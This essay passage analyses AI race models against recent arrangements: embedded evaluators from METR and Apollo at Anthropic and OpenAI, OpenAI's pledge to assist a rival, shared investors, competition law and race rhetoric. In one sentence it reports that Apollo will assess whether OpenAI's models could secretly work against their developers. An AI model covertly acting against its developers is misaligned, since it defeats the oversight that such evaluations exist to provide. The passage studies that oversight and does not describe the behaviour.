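In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

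Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

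METR's arrangement is more independent. Six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They may publish their findings without Anthropic's consent. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

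On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI grants access based on what each assessment needs instead of treating evaluators like employees. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

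In a race model, embedded evaluators shorten the time before rivals learn how a developer is behaving. For cooperation to hold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players with δ = 0.9 had to detect cheating within six rounds. If a round lasts a month and a developer starts cheating when a four-month assessment begins, the evaluators would have to publish within two months of finishing for rivals to find out in time.

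So far, however, the evaluators look mainly at safety. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from METR. A rival that read the reports would learn something about each company's precautions but perhaps little about its speed, which firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to observe. Test results also often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test, researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A reassuring report could therefore lead a rival to hold back when it shouldn't.

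METR now works with both companies. None of the race models includes a third party with inside access to two rivals. Such an evaluator could tell each company that the other was keeping a promise, without revealing the other's methods. Its staff could also accidentally pass on an idea, narrowing the capability gap between the companies.

### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. For example, it might do this if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

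If a developer kept such a promise, the number of rivals would fall and the leader's lead would grow. Suppose that e = 1 in the 2013 model and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second developer and 0.7 ahead of the third, so the risk is 80%. If the second developer stands down, the risk falls to 30%, and help that adds 0.3 to the leader's capability removes the remaining risk. A merger between two laggards can have the opposite effect by creating a stronger challenger.

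OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI to qualify for its help. Several projects, including OpenAI's own, might have a better-than-even chance of success at the same time, and the trigger doesn't specify which of them should stop. OpenAI would also have to keep the promise when AGI seemed near, which is when cheating is most tempting in the repeated games. Still, the promise could reward care before then, because a reckless leader wouldn't qualify for help.

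### Shared owners, suppliers and staff

Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent it computing power, while developing models that compete with Anthropic's. Shared ownership can reduce enmity. If an investor owns 20% of the laggard and 10% of the leader, and cares only about its money, a win for the leader is worth half as much to it as a win for the laggard. A laggard run in the investor's interest therefore has an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, this raises the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.6.

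When information is public, this works only if the investor influences the laggard, because the leader's precautions depend on how much the developers behind it mind losing. Minority shareholders may have little influence. Their money can also pay for more computing power, which, depending on the number of developers, raises or lowers risk in the market models.

Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers. Such a supplier earns more when many customers with large budgets compete, so it has a commercial reason to keep many developers in the race. It could also slow them all by selling fewer chips, or widen a capability gap by favouring one customer. A cloud provider may learn the size of a customer's training run from the customer's use of its computers, which is information that other rivals lack.

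Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them. If they know how to make models more capable, a laggard that hires them catches up, and in the 2013 model with public information the leader then becomes less careful. If they know how to test models, their new employer's precautions take less effort. Former colleagues at rival companies may also find it easier to believe each other's promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the movement of staff between laboratories and countries as a sign that no full race to AGI is under way, since they would expect racing governments and companies to stop it.

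### What competition law allows

American courts treat agreements between competitors to restrict output as among the clearest violations of competition law, and an agreement to delay new models could look similar. Arguing that the delay is for safety may not help, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court had also explained, in a 1940 case about oil companies, that encouragement from officials is not enough to protect such agreements, so a voluntary accord at the White House would not by itself protect companies that agreed to slow down.

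Competition law can also protect safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. AI companies that negotiated a common standard in private could likewise settle on a low one.

Joint safety research carries less legal risk because American courts weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its system to comply with competition law, but its 2026 brief warns that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine sharing.

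A legal penalty for agreements can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In the trust dilemma where two players get 3 each for holding back and a lone racer gets 2, a fine of 1.5 on each party to an agreement would cut the reward for joint restraint to 1.5. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The fine would not apply to firms that pace without an agreement, which is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm responds to what it sees the other do. Privately exchanging development plans would make this easier but might give a court evidence of an agreement, so published reports from independent evaluators are probably safer.

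### Companies are not single players

Race models give each developer one set of payoffs, but a developer's board, managers and staff may want different things. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. In the group's view, the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity when they decide on safety and security issues.

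Suppose that a board with such a duty always insists on full precautions. If its company is behind in a two-developer race, the leader can take full precautions too. If its company is ahead, the result depends on the size of the lead. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6. If the board insists on 1, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.7, so the risk falls from 40% to about 30%, although the careful company loses. With a lead of 0.4, the board's insistence raises the risk from 20% to about 40%, because the leader would already have been fairly careful and now loses to a less careful rival.

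Employees can make rushing less attractive to a developer by resigning or by speaking to outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei's call for a slower pace came after researchers had left Anthropic and warned about the technology's dangers. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, evaluators will learn less if employees fear losing their jobs for talking to them.

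Governments are divided in their aims too. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration talks about winning the AI race but has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that wanted only to win would probably not do this, so the administration may also want export income.

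### Does talk of a race create one?

Most race models treat enmity and trust as fixed numbers, but politicians and company heads can change both by what they say. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that describing AI development as a race does harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages careful discussion and cooperation. It can also start a race by persuading others that they must compete.

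Rendall and colleagues apply this argument to the United States and China. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with past cases in which interest groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

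The RAND game with c = 40, where restraint requires more than 60% confidence in the rival, shows how this could happen. If two countries are each 65% confident and a series of speeches lowers this to 55%, both will race, even though only their beliefs have changed.

An obvious objection is that denying a real race does not end it. If the rival is already racing, or if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, describing it in kinder language does not change a country's best choice, and a country that believed the description might fall behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that China's public statements and visible investment do not suggest a race to AGI. This evidence is limited because a government could hide its intentions, although it could not easily hide a project of the necessary size. The argument also applies better to states than to American AI companies, which compete for customers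 and to build the best models.

Both sides can accept that exaggeration is harmful. Structural biologists greatly overestimated their chance of losing a race, so accurate information would have given them less reason to hurry, even though they did have rivals. For AI, this is a reason to publish what is known about a rival's spending and progress rather than declare that there is or isn't a race.

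Talk can raise enmity as well as lower trust. In the 2013 model with no information, two developers and µ = 1, both developers take full precautions if enmity (e) is 0.5. If e rises to 0.8, their safety level falls to about 0.63 and the risk rises from zero to about 38%. Suppose that enmity depends on conduct over a series of races, staying at 0.5 while rivals are careful and rising to 0.8 once they cut corners. Either kind of conduct could then sustain itself through its effect on enmity, whereas the model has only one equilibrium for each fixed level of enmity. Joint safety research, which Rendall and colleagues recommend to the United States and China, could therefore have a lasting effect by keeping enmity low, even if it produced few technical results.

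### Which omissions could reverse a result

A link between developers is most likely to reverse a model's result if it gives them a new way to respond to one another. A link that changes only enmity, capability or the number of rivals usually just raises or lowers the predicted risk.

| Omission | Likely effect on the models' results |
|---|---|
| Shared owners | Changes the size of the risk by lowering enmity, if the owners influence the laggard |
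| Movement of staff | Usually changes the size of the risk by narrowing the gap or making precautions cheaper |
| Shared safety methods | Can reverse the expected benefit of safety research if they mainly protect reckless developers |
| Embedded evaluators | Can reverse the 2013 warning about public information, if rivals learn of each other's conduct in time to respond |
| Competition law | Can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma by penalizing agreements |
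| Divided companies | Can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which company is careful and how large the lead is |
| Changing enmity | Can add a careful equilibrium to a race that seemed bound to be hasty, or a hasty one to a race that seemed safe |

Embedded evaluators are the most promising of these because companies have already let them in. But to reverse the 2013 result, they would have to report on the pace of development as well as safety at several rival companies at about the same time.
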